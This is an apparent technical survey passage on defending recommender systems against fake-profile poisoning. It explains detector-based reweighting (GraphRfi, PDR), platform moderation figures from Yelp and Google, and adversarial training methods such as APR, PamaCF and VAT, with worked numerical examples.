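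The operator can also reduce a suspicious account's weight in training, as LoRec does. In the worked example, halving the weight of both fakes has the same effect as removing one of them, and the target item's score falls from 0.41 to 0.26. With weights of 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. But the target item would still come first for the three affected users, because the only other item they have not tried scores zero. Reducing weights works better when other items compete for the same places in the list.

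If a detector wrongly flags a genuine user, reducing that user's weight in training does less harm than closing their account. In simple matrix factorisation, the weight multiplies all of the user's errors equally, so it doesn't change which embedding fits them best. A lower weight does reduce their influence on the item embeddings. This matters most for niche items, because a few people may provide all the evidence about who likes them.

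Large review platforms combine these approaches. Yelp received about 22 million reviews in 2025, according to the announcement of its 2025 Trust & Safety Report. Its software recommended about 70% of them and classed 17% as "not recommended", while staff removed 11% and reviewers withdrew 2%. Reviews classed as not recommended stay on the site in a less prominent place but don't count towards a business's star rating, so they effectively have a weight of zero. The software makes these decisions, and employees can't override them for an individual business. When Yelp closes an account for suspected deception, it also removes the account's reviews. It closed more than 1.3 million accounts in 2025, mostly because of a wave of fake airline support lines. It closed fewer than 2,000 for review exchange rings and similar activity.

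Google Maps also restricts reviews of businesses under attack. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, writes that when spam reviews of a business suddenly increase, Google removes the fake content, pauses new reviews and tells both the owner and the public. In 2025, Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews and restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts. A recommender could similarly hold back new interactions with an item during a suspicious surge. The operator would not have to decide immediately which accounts were fake, but genuine interactions would be delayed too.

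These policies concern published reviews, and other rules may apply to a recommender's training data, but Yelp's record shows why it helps to be able to reverse a decision. Amos and colleagues compared the status of reviews of 201 businesses in 2012 and 2020. Of the reviews that Yelp did not recommend in 2012 and that were still on the site in 2020, 41.3% had become recommended. Only 3.9% had moved the other way. Yelp could restore reviews because it had not deleted them. Amos and colleagues suggest that Yelp at first leans towards not recommending a review and corrects itself later.

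Mistakes may also affect some users more than others. In *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, Singhal and Pacheco (2025) found that Yelp disproportionately classed reviews by less established users as not recommended. Genuine new users resemble newly created fakes in having little history. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate separately for new accounts, since a low overall rate can hide a high rate among them.

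### GraphRfi: training the detector and recommender together

GraphRfi sets the weights automatically by training a recommender and a detector together. The recommender weights each user by the detector's estimate of how likely that user is to be genuine, and the detector uses the recommender's error on the user's ratings as evidence. Zhang and colleagues reason that genuine people behave consistently, so an accurate recommender should predict their ratings better than it predicts a fraudster's.

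The recommender is a graph network that, like LightGCN, computes embeddings from the links between users and items, but each user's embedding starts as a list of behavioural features. These include the number of products the user has rated, the share of ratings at each star level, the time between the first and last rating, the votes other people gave the user's reviews, and the length of the username. Items start with random embeddings.

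The network then computes a message from each item to every user who rated it, combining the item's embedding with a learned embedding for the number of stars. It adds up each user's messages, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as informative, and uses the total to compute a new embedding for the user. It computes new item embeddings in the same way, using messages from the users who rated each item. Another small network predicts the rating from the user's and item's new embeddings.

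The detector works with the user's new embedding and one additional number, the mean squared error on that user's ratings:

$$\text{error}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u}(r_{u,i}-\hat{r}_{u,i})^2$$

It passes both to a neural random forest, a set of five decision trees. Each branch of these trees assigns a probability to going left, whereas an ordinary decision tree sends each case either left or right. Each end point has a probability that the user is fake. Suppose a tree has one branch and sends a user left with probability 0.8. If the left end point has a fake probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the tree's estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The forest averages its trees' estimates. Because these estimates change smoothly with the input, training can adjust the forest and the graph network together.

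The whole system minimises one joint loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(u,i)} g_u\,(r_{u,i}-\hat{r}_{u,i})^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_u -\log \ell_u$$

$M$ is the number of ratings and $N$ is the number of users. $g_u$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ is genuine. $\ell_u$ is the probability the detector assigns to the user's label, so $\ell_u = g_u$ if the label is "genuine" and $\ell_u = 1-g_u$ if it is "fake". The constant $\lambda$ balances the two parts, and Zhang and colleagues got their best results on Yelp with $\lambda = 5$.

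The first part sums the recommender's squared errors, weighting each by the user's $g_u$. If a prediction is wrong by two stars, the squared error is 4. It adds 3.8 to the sum for a user with $g_u = 0.95$ but only 0.2 for a user with $g_u = 0.05$, so the suspicious user's ratings have little influence on training. The system could bring this part to zero by classifying every user as fake, so the second part penalises estimates that disagree with the labels.

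The detector therefore depends on the labels, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on 80% of the labelled users. Among the rest, it found 99.2% of the fraudsters on Yelp and 98.6% on Amazon. GraphRfi also predicted genuine ratings more accurately than matrix factorisation did. On Yelp, its error was 0.8% lower with no fraudsters in the training data and 15.5% lower with all of them. These rating tests did not measure how many users would have seen a promoted item.

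Fake users can also still influence the model through the graph. The weight $g_u$ reduces the penalty for predicting their ratings badly, but their links remain in the graph, so the items they rated still receive their messages. The network can learn to downweight those messages, but the loss does not directly require this.

### Why mislabelled fakes regained their influence

Lai and Zhou (2022), in *How Fraudster Detection Contributes to Robust Recommendation*, tested what happens to GraphRfi when some of its labels are wrong. Wrong labels are likely after a new attack, because the operator has to label the new accounts with whatever detector is available, and that detector will miss some fakes. Lai and Zhou divided users into four types.

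| Type | Account | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| I | Genuine user | Genuine |
| II | Fake already in the data | Fake |
| III | Fake added by the attack | Fake |
| IV | Fake added by the attack | Genuine |

The parameter $\tau$ is the share of added fakes that carry the correct label, and it is 30% in the main experiments. On the YelpCHI data, which has 38,063 users, a 1% attack adds about 381 fakes. About 114 of them are labelled "fake", and the other 267 go into training as genuine users.

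Lai and Zhou then attacked the system with their own method, MetaC. It assumes an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm and all the genuine data, and who computes the fake ratings by simulating how the recommender will learn from them. Each fake user gives at most 15 ratings. With $\tau$ at 30%, MetaC promoted its target items through GraphRfi more successfully than any other attack they tried, at every budget from 0.3% to 2%.

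The researchers tracked each group's anomaly score, the estimated probability that a user is fake, throughout training. The correctly labelled fakes kept high scores, so the recommender continued to discount their ratings. The scores of the mislabelled fakes fell steadily until they were close to those of genuine users. This raised the mislabelled fakes' weights, and the recommender learned from their ratings almost as if they were genuine.

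The second part of the joint loss explains the decline. If the detector correctly gives a mislabelled fake a 90% probability of being fake, the penalty is −log 0.1, or 2.30. If it wrongly gives a probability of 10%, the penalty is only 0.11. Training therefore pushes the detector towards the false label, and a flexible network can eventually fit the false label of each individual account.

Lai and Zhou also write that GraphRfi is vulnerable at any value of $\tau$. If this includes values near 100%, mislabelling can't be the whole explanation, because almost no fakes would be mislabelled. The links that fakes keep in the graph are a plausible second cause, though these experiments did not test it separately.

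Deleting detected fakes did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers removed the added fakes that were correctly labelled and trained GraphRfi on the remaining accounts, the target items were sometimes promoted as well as before or better. Lai and Zhou attribute this to lost supervision, since the deleted accounts were also the detector's best examples of the current attack. An operator can avoid this by keeping confirmed fakes in the detector's training data but excluding them from the recommender's.

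### PDR: labels that can change during training

Lai and Zhou's fix, the Posterior Detection-Recommendation system (PDR), treats each label as evidence that may be wrong. The journal version, *Toward Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2023), extends PDR from GraphRfi to matrix factorisation.

Each user starts with a probability of being fake that depends on the label. In the experiments, this was 99% for users labelled fake and 20% for users labelled genuine. A small neural network then makes its own estimate from the user's embedding. Its loss replaces the second part of GraphRfi's and can be rearranged as

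$$L_{\text{IP}} = \sum_c Q_c\log Q_c \;-\; \sum_u\sum_c q_u(c)\log p_u(c)$$

Here $c$ is either "fake" or "genuine", $p_u(c)$ is the starting probability, $q_u(c)$ is the network's estimate, and $Q_c$ is the sum of the estimates for class $c$ over all users. The first sum discourages putting all users in the same class, and the second favours estimates that agree with the starting probabilities. Together they allow the network to assign a user to a class that differs from the label when the embedding supports it.

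The starting value of 20% suits YelpCHI, where about a fifth of users are labelled fake, but it would be a poor choice for most platforms. Whenever less than a fifth of accounts are labelled fake, this loss is lowest when the estimated fakes add up to a fifth of all accounts. On the invented platform, it would pull the estimates towards 20,000 fakes when there are only 1,000, and would reduce the weight of many genuine users. Lai and Zhou describe the starting values as settings that depend on the detector that produced the labels. The operator has to set them with the platform's own share of undetected fakes in mind.

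PDR also revises the starting probabilities. Lai and Zhou noticed that the network's estimates drifted back towards these initial values with longer training, probably because of overfitting. So once the detector is reasonably accurate, PDR raises the starting probability of being fake for users whose estimate is above 0.85 and lowers it for those below 0.4. For a mislabelled fake with a starting probability of 0.20 and an estimate of 0.90, one revision moves the starting probability 5% of the way towards the estimate, to 0.235. The confidence thresholds become stricter as training continues, so PDR revises fewer users' starting probabilities.

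The next table gives the target hit ratio, T-HR@10, for matrix factorisation with $\tau$ at 30%. "Fixed labels" uses a detector like PDR's but trains it on labels that don't change, as GraphRfi does. PoisonT is an earlier optimised attack. Without an attack, the ratio was 21.4% on YelpCHI and 18.3% on Movies, a set of Amazon film and television reviews.

| Data and attack | Attack budget | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
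|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpCHI, PoisonT | 1% | 30.2% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| YelpCHI, PoisonT | 2% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 1% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| YelpCHI, MetaC | 2% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Movies, PoisonT | 1% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| Movies, PoisonT | 2% | 40.7% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Movies, MetaC | 1% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Movies, MetaC | 2% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

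PDR had the lowest ratio in every row, but the benefit of revisable labels varied greatly. Against the 1% MetaC attack on YelpCHI, fixed labels prevented 74% of the increase caused by the attack and PDR prevented 80%, so most of the protection came from having a detector set the weights. Against PoisonT on Movies, revisable labels raised the share prevented from 41% to 90%. PDR also prevented about 90% of the increase from a MetaC attack on Movies with a 0.3% budget, but only 16% when the budget was 1%.

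The ratios are far higher than the fractions of a per cent in the Gowalla experiments, partly because YelpCHI is so small. It has 201 items and fewer than two ratings per user, so a 1% attack with 15 ratings per fake adds about 8.5% to the total number of ratings. The Movies results depend heavily on individual target items. Without an attack, each of the five targets appeared in the top 50 of exactly 20% of users on average, although the catalogue has 71,187 items. This suggests that one target was already in every user's list and the other four were in none. Each additional target that entered users' lists would then raise the average by up to 20 percentage points.

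The undefended results also show how much harm missed fakes can do. MetaC reached 33.5% on YelpCHI with a budget of 0.3% and 42.6% with 0.5%. A detector that removed 60% of a 1% attack with no false positives would leave a budget of 0.4%. If the remaining fakes worked as well as an attack designed at that size, the ratio would be between those two figures, still well above the 21.4% without an attack.

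When Lai and Zhou added PDR to GraphRfi, PDR again limited promotion better than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with the size of the attack. It gave high anomaly scores even to fake profiles labelled genuine. On YelpCHI, PDR also beat deletion across the values of $\tau$ they tried, and it improved as more labels were correct.

The existing labels in these data sets are doubtful. YelpCHI labels users as fake if Yelp filtered out any of their reviews. Amos and colleagues revisited what appear to be the same 201 businesses, and Yelp had since reinstated 41% of the filtered reviews still on its site. PDR starts by assuming that only 1% of users labelled fake are genuine. Reinstatement doesn't prove that a review was honest, but a gap this large makes 1% hard to defend. In the Movies data, the labels come from readers' votes on whether reviews were helpful, and about half of the users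 count as fake, though some may only have written unpopular reviews.

Lai and Zhou designed MetaC's fake profiles to defeat GraphRfi or undefended matrix factorisation, then tested PDR against them. They report no attack redesigned to defeat PDR. An attacker who knew about PDR could include its detector in the simulation and look for profiles that promote the target item while keeping a low anomaly score.

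## Training the recommender to withstand fake profiles

Adversarial training changes the loss so that recommendations depend less on the exact position of any embedding. It does not distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones.

### The pairwise ranking loss

The matrix factorisation in the earlier worked example tried to reproduce the cells of the interaction matrix. A recommender only has to put items in the right order, so many systems minimise a ranking loss instead. The usual choice is Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which works on triples: a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has used, and an item $j$ that they have not. The difference between the two items' scores is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows:

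$$L_{\text{BPR}} = \sum_{(u,i,j)} -\ln \sigma(\hat{r}_{u,i}-\hat{r}_{u,j})$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Most versions add a small penalty on embeddings with large norms. The loss for one triple is 0.693 when the items' scores are equal, 0.049 when the margin is 3, and 3.049 when the margin is −3.

Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0), has used an item with embedding (0.8, 0.2), and has not used an item with embedding (0.5, 0.6). The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. Training then moves the embeddings to widen the margin. The size of this update is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.43 here but only 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training changes well-ordered pairs little.

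There are too many triples to use them all, so a system typically pairs each recorded interaction with one unused item chosen at random. This helps an attacker, because fake profiles can make the target item come up as the preferred item far more often than as the unused one. In one pass through the Gowalla training data (an epoch), each item comes up as the unused item only about 20 times, but if 300 fake profiles all contain the target item, it comes up as the preferred item 300 times.

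### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

In *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, He, He and colleagues (2018) first tested how fragile a model trained with BPR is. They shifted every embedding of a trained matrix factorisation by a distance of 0.4 and measured the change in NDCG, a measure like the hit ratio that gives more credit to correct items near the top of the list. On Gowalla, shifts in random directions lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while shifts in the direction that most increased the loss lowered it by 21.2%.

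The number of dimensions accounts for much of this difference. Each embedding had 64 numbers, and a random vector in 64 dimensions typically has only about an eighth of its length along any particular line. A random change is also as likely to help as to harm.

Their method, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), adds the loss at the worst perturbation to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{APR}}(\Theta) = L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta_{\text{adv}})$$

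$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)$$

$\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings, $\Delta$ for the perturbations and $\lambda$ for the weight of the additional term. The limit $\epsilon$ applies separately to the length of each embedding's perturbation.

Finding the exact worst perturbation is too hard, so APR takes one step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

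$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. For the user's embedding, this direction runs from the used item towards the unused one. In the example, the difference between the two items is (0.8, 0.2) − (0.5, 0.6) = (0.3, −0.4), which has a length of 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the worst perturbation of the user is (−0.3, 0.4), and the user moves to (0.7, 0.4). The scores become 0.64 and 0.59, so the margin falls to 0.05 and the loss rises to 0.668.

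The fall in the margin is always $\epsilon$ times the distance between the items:

$$(p_u+\Delta_u)\cdot(q_i-q_j) = p_u\cdot(q_i-q_j) - \epsilon\,\|q_i-q_j\|$$

The margin is then 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A perturbation of the same size at right angles to the line between the items, such as (0.4, 0.3), would not have changed the margin.

APR also perturbs the items. In the example, it moves the used item to (0.3, 0.2) and the unused one to (1, 0.6), and with all three perturbations the margin drops to −0.65. The worst combination within the same limits would give a margin of about −1.13. The one-step method doesn't reach it because it calculates the items' shifts from the user's original position rather than the shifted one. The approximation improves as $\epsilon$ gets smaller relative to the embeddings.

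The training loop is short:

1. Train the model with ordinary BPR until it has mostly converged.
2. Draw a batch of triples.
3. Calculate the gradient for each embedding in the batch and scale it to length $\epsilon$.
4. Calculate the loss at the original embeddings and at the perturbed ones, and add the two with weight $\lambda$.
5. Update the original embeddings to reduce this sum, treating the perturbations as fixed, and then discard the perturbations.
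6. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

He et al. start from a trained model because they consider perturbations useful only once a model begins to overfit, that is, to learn chance patterns in its training data as well as users' real tastes. At that stage, the ordinary loss makes only small corrections. For a triple with a margin of 3, it pushes with a strength of 0.05. If the perturbation cuts the margin to 1.5, the additional term pushes with a strength of 0.18, nearly four times as hard.

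Models trained this way were much less sensitive to the same kind of perturbation. On Gowalla, a perturbation of 0.5 reduced NDCG by 26.3% after BPR but only 2.9% after APR. Part of this improvement could come from longer embeddings alone. If every embedding in the example were twice as long, the items would keep the same order, but the margin would be 1.2 and the distance between the items would be 1. The same perturbation of the user would then remove 42% of the margin instead of 83%. He and colleagues did find that APR lengthened the embeddings. They point out that longer embeddings alone would not improve accuracy on new data, as APR did, so APR must have done something more. But we still can't tell from the smaller loss of NDCG how much of the resistance is due to something other than longer embeddings.

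### Why a limit on embeddings does not limit an attack

He and colleagues designed APR to improve accuracy on new data, not to stop fake profiles, and described research on injected profiles as "orthogonal to our work". Later researchers adopted the method as a defence against poisoning, which is a different threat.

Fake profiles move the embeddings through the training data, with no guarantee that the shift stays below $\epsilon$. In the earlier example with items A, B, C and T, two fakes moved the target item by 0.30, and ten would move it by 0.50. The attacker's resources limit the number of fakes, and the operator's choice of $\epsilon$ has no effect on it.

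It is also hard to measure how far an attack has moved an embedding. Rotating all the embeddings together changes no dot product, and therefore no recommendation, but a quarter turn moves a user from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Two training runs on identical data can differ by such a rotation. So an operator who wants to compare an attack's effect with $\epsilon$ must first align the embeddings from before and after the attack, and there is no simple conversion from an attack budget of 1% to a value of $\epsilon$.

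APR also doesn't directly protect the comparison an attack exploits. Each triple compares an item the user has used with one they have not, but recommendation lists rank only unused items against each other. In the earlier example, the attack put T above C for users 1 to 3, who had not used either item. Neither BPR nor the perturbed loss trains the model to rank one of these items above the other for those users. APR can lower T's score by protecting the lead of A and B, but it lowers C's in the same way. It can therefore protect against T overtaking C only indirectly, through embeddings that represent users' tastes better.

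Finally, the fake profiles stay in the training data, and APR treats their preferences like everyone else's. When a triple consists of a fake profile, the target item and some other item, the perturbed loss trains the model to keep ranking the target item above the other one even if the embeddings shift. The method therefore reinforces some of the associations the attacker planted.

### Why it may help anyway

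The argument for APR as a defence is that an attack on matrix factorisation can change recommendations only by changing the embeddings, and small shifts are harmless, whatever their cause, if the margins are large enough. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the used item stays ahead as long as the user's embedding moves by less than 0.6, which is the margin divided by the distance between the items (0.3/0.5). Training against perturbations rewards increases in this safe distance. Because APR looks for a harmful direction separately for each triple, it prepares the model for many possible shifts, and the defender doesn't need to know which item the attacker will promote.

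In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the argument for a much simplified recommender. It has one item, which each user either likes ($r = 1$) or dislikes ($r = -1$). The embeddings of users who like the item are scattered around a point $\bar{u}$, and those of users who dislike it around $-\bar{u}$. The item's embedding starts as the average of the users' embeddings, with the sign reversed for those who dislike it. The system predicts that a user likes the item if the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings is positive. The recommendation error is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

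They prove that, after some ordinary training, one epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary epoch. A second theorem gives the same result when the data contains fake users whose embeddings the attacker chooses freely within a fixed range. Both theorems require that users with opposite tastes be well separated and that

$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(\|p_u\|,\|\bar{u}\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

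where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The number of fake users does not appear in the condition. The theorems therefore compare adversarial training with ordinary training on the same poisoned data, and they set no attack budget up to which the model is safe.

The reason for the lower error is visible in a single update. An ordinary step adds $\eta r q$ to the user's embedding, where $q$ is the item's embedding. Working through the gradient for an adversarial step gives

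$$p_u \leftarrow \left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\|p_u\|}\right)p_u + (1+\lambda)\,\eta\, r\, q$$

The update shortens the old embedding slightly and adds a larger step towards the right answer. The condition on $\epsilon$ keeps the first bracket positive, so shortening the embedding does not reverse its direction.

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a user embedding of length 1, an ordinary step produces $p_u + 0.1rq$ and an adversarial step produces $0.95p_u + 0.2rq$. The weight of the new information relative to the old embedding is 0.1 after the ordinary step and 0.21 after the adversarial one. With $\epsilon = 0$, the adversarial step would still give it a weight of 0.2, because the adversarial objective would contain the ordinary loss twice. Most of the theoretical advantage in this example therefore comes from doubling the step size, which an operator could also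 do by doubling the learning rate.

Larger steps can't explain all the practical gains. After training a model for 1,000 epochs, He et al. continued ordinary training on one copy and trained another with APR. The first copy hardly improved, while the second copy's hit ratio for the top 100 on Yelp rose from 17.2% to 18.8%. Zhang et al. also isolate the perturbation's effect in theory, showing that within the condition above, a larger $\epsilon$ raises both the lower and upper bounds on how much the error can fall in each epoch.

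The condition is too loose to help an operator choose $\epsilon$. With embeddings of length 1, $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.05, it allows any $\epsilon$ below 20, but in the experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy collapsed when $\epsilon$ was much above 1. A recommender with thousands of competing items also behaves differently from a model with one item, and Zhang and colleagues list the simplified model among the limitations of their work.

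Better recommendations do not necessarily mean fewer appearances of the target item. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attack inevitably raises recommendation error, so reducing the error should also reduce the damage. But in their Gowalla results for matrix factorisation under a random attack, APR raised accuracy (HR@20) for genuine users from 11.3% to 12.9%, while the target items' average T-HR@50 rose from 0.148% to 0.201%. This increase in T-HR@50 is small compared with the variation between runs. Against the DP attack, APR reduced T-HR@50 from 0.201% to 0.034%.

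The most useful product of the theory is a reason to treat users differently. A user with a long embedding can tolerate a larger perturbation than one with a short embedding. Zhang and colleagues checked this with five Gowalla users under a random attack. Each user's recommendations improved as the perturbation grew and then became much worse beyond a certain size, which varied from user to user. Their method, PamaCF, sets the size for each user as

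$$\epsilon_u = \rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|p_u\|-\overline{\|p\|}}{\overline{\|p\|}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\|p\|}$ is the average length of the users' embeddings and $\rho$ sets the overall scale. A user of average length gets $0.5\rho$, and one of twice the average length gets $0.73\rho$. The best values of $\rho$ on Gowalla were between 0.7 and 0.9, which gives the average user a perturbation of 0.35 to 0.45, close to the uniform 0.5 that He and colleagues recommend.

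### Vulnerability-aware training

Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT) also varies the size of the perturbation, but bases it on how likely an attack is to affect each user. Zhang and colleagues developed it after observing that most attacks affect only a minority of users. A perturbation large enough to protect those users may make recommendations worse for the rest.

To find out which users were vulnerable, they attacked matrix factorisation and LightGCN with random and bandwagon profiles on Gowalla. They trained for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs, counting a user as affected if any target item was in that user's top 50. Most users were never affected. Almost none were affected at every check, and most of those who were ever affected switched between affected and unaffected several times. A fixed list of vulnerable users would therefore soon have been out of date.

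The researchers then compared each user's status with their training loss at the time. In the LightGCN results, users with a lower loss, whose histories the model fitted more closely, were generally more likely to be affected by the attack. The researchers attribute this to fake profiles creating false associations between ordinary items and the target, which a model that fits a user closely is more likely to learn too. This is a correlation, and most users with a low loss were still unaffected. But the loss is an attractive indicator for a defender because it is available during training and doesn't depend on knowing the target item.

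VAT therefore aims to give users with a low loss larger perturbations. It multiplies an overall size $\rho$ by a weight between 0 and 1, which the paper prints as

$$g_u = \sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar{L}}{\bar{L}}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where $L_u$ is the user's loss and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all users. As printed, this formula does the opposite of what the text describes. A user whose loss is half the average gets $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, while one whose loss is one and a half times the average gets $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. All users below the average get weights of at most 0.27, and all users above it get more than 0.5.

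Reversing the sign inside $\sigma$ fixes the direction, but the weight still jumps, now from nearly 1 to nearly 0, as a user's loss crosses the average. Removing the inverse as well gives a smooth rule, much like the one in PamaCF. The table compares the three rules.

| User's loss, relative to the average | Weight as printed | Sign reversed | Sign reversed, no inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
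| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The error may be only in the printed formula, in which case the published results still describe the intended method. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who plans to use VAT should check which version of the formula it contains. If the experiments did use the printed weights, VAT's success would need a different explanation, because the users it was meant to protect most would have received the smallest perturbations. The weights in the third column are an untested alternative, so an operator who uses them can't assume the published results apply.

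Apart from this weight, training proceeds as in APR. The system recalculates each user's loss during training, so the perturbation changes with the user's vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues expect a second benefit for users with a low loss whom the attack does not reach. The model may have overfitted these users, and larger perturbations can correct that.

They illustrate the trade-off with two users under a bandwagon attack. Uniform perturbations of 0.2 preserved the first user's recommendations but failed to keep the target item out of the second user's. Uniform perturbations of 0.7 protected the second user but made the first user's recommendations worse. VAT did well for both, and across the main experiments it reduced attack success by 21.5% on average compared with the best competing defence in each test. *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*,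 by Long, Chen and Chen, combines adversarial training with data cleaning.

### Adding profiles that help the model

APR, PamaCF and VAT all perturb embeddings, so none of them closes the gap between embeddings and data. Adversarial Poisoning Training, which Wu and colleagues proposed in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), works on the data instead. The defender adds invented profiles of their own, chosen to lower the model's error. The objective can be written as two nested problems:

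$$\min_{D^*}\; L\big(\hat{\Theta}(D^*)\big), \qquad \hat{\Theta}(D^*) = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{train}}(D\cup D^*;\Theta)$$

$D$ is the service's data, including any fake profiles, and $D^*$ is the set of added defence profiles. The inner problem is to train the model on both, and the outer problem is to choose the defence profiles that give the trained model the lowest error. The whole problem has the same structure as an optimised attack, with the attacker's goal replaced by the defender's.

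Retraining the model for every candidate profile would take far too long. Wu and colleagues therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of an additional profile from a model that has been trained only once. In the standard form, adding a profile $z$ with a small weight changes the error in proportion to

$$-\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ determines the direction in which the profile would push the model's parameters, $H$ measures how strongly the existing data holds them in place, and $\nabla L$ measures how the error changes as they move. Suppose a model has a single parameter, with $H = 4$ and $\nabla \ell(z) = 1$. Adding the profile moves the parameter by −1/4. If the error rises by 2 for each unit increase in the parameter, this move lowers the error by about 0.5. The defender can estimate the change in error for many candidate profiles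 and keep those with the most negative values.

The earlier example shows how such profiles can counter an attack. With two fakes in the data, users 1 to 3 had a score of 0.41 for the target item T. Adding two defence profiles that contain A and B but not T reduces this score to 0.30 and the total squared error on the genuine users' rows from 0.55 to 0.29. Adding ten reduces the score to 0.14. The added profiles weaken the false association between T and the other two items.

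But the operator doesn't know which rows are genuine. Over all seven original rows, fakes included, the same two defence profiles raise the error from 1.10 to 1.18, because the model now fits the fakes less well. A defender who judged candidates by that total would reject these two profiles. The problem is severe here because two of the seven accounts are fake. If fakes were 1% of accounts and had profiles of ordinary length, genuine users would account for most of the total. The defender should also measure the error on interactions held out of training, because a model that already fits its training data as well as it can will not fit the same data better after the defender adds more profiles.

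The method is appealing because the defender and the attacker change the same thing, which makes their budgets comparable. But the defence profiles are invented behaviour, and too many could distort recommendations in ways that the chosen error measure misses. Zhang and colleagues cite the method as evidence that adversarial training improves robustness against poisoning, and modelled their theory on a similar simplified recommender. They left the method out of the experiments on both VAT and PamaCF, so those results can't show whether it works better than perturbing embeddings.

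### Tuning and training time

APR adds two settings to those of BPR. The weight $\lambda$ is the easier to choose. He and colleagues found that results improved as $\lambda$ rose to about 1 and then stayed nearly the same up to 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also settled on 1 for VAT, but they warn that much larger values make results vary more between runs and can prevent training from converging. With PamaCF, accuracy gradually declined when $\lambda$ was too high.

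The perturbation size $\epsilon$ needs more care. With APR, values below 0.1 had little effect, 0.5 worked well on all three data sets, and values above 1 did great damage. The effect of a given $\epsilon$ depends on the length of the embeddings, as the doubling example showed, so 0.5 may be far too large or too small for another model. A sensible way to start is to measure the average embedding length after ordinary training and try a range of fractions of it as $\epsilon$.

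An operator usually has to choose these settings without an example of the attack to come. One option is to choose them by accuracy on held-out data, as He and colleagues did. This would have worked well for VAT on Gowalla, where accuracy was highest with $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and resistance to attack stopped improving at about 0.6. On other data, the most accurate settings may not be the most resistant, because accuracy doesn't measure an attack's effect on the target item. The operator can measure that effect directly by simulating an attack on a copy of the data.

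Adversarial training roughly doubles the work per batch. The system calculates one gradient at the original embeddings, which also supplies the direction of the perturbation, and a second at the perturbed embeddings. If 1,000 epochs of BPR take one hour, another 1,000 with APR would take about two more, so the full procedure takes about three times as long as the ordinary training alone. VAT and PamaCF add only the computation needed to track users' losses or embedding lengths. Searching for good settings can take more computation than either, since testing every combination of ten values of $\epsilon$ and ten of $\lambda$ requires 100 training runs.

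*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) presents SharpCF, a variant intended to avoid APR's extra computation. Zhang and colleagues found its training unstable with LightGCN and on the MIND data, and report results for it only with matrix factorisation on the other two data sets.

### Effect on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training has tended to make recommenders more accurate on ordinary data, although it often makes image classifiers less accurate. He and colleagues held out one interaction per user and found that APR improved on BPR by 11.2% on average across their measures and data sets. A model trained with APR using 32 numbers per embedding outperformed one trained with BPR using 64.

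The next table gives HR@20 in per cent for matrix factorisation without an attack, from the VAT and PamaCF experiments.

| Data | Interactions per user | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 34 | 11.35 | 13.06 | 13.42 | 13.48 |
| Yelp2018 | 49 | 3.76 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 4.18 |
| MIND | 146 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

APR improved accuracy by 15% on Gowalla, 9% on Yelp2018 and 1% on MIND, so the gain was smallest where the model had the most data about each user. This fits the idea that perturbations mainly prevent overfitting, which is worse when data is scarce. He et al. also saw smaller gains with short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. Three data sets that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm this, but an operator with long user histories should expect a smaller improvement.

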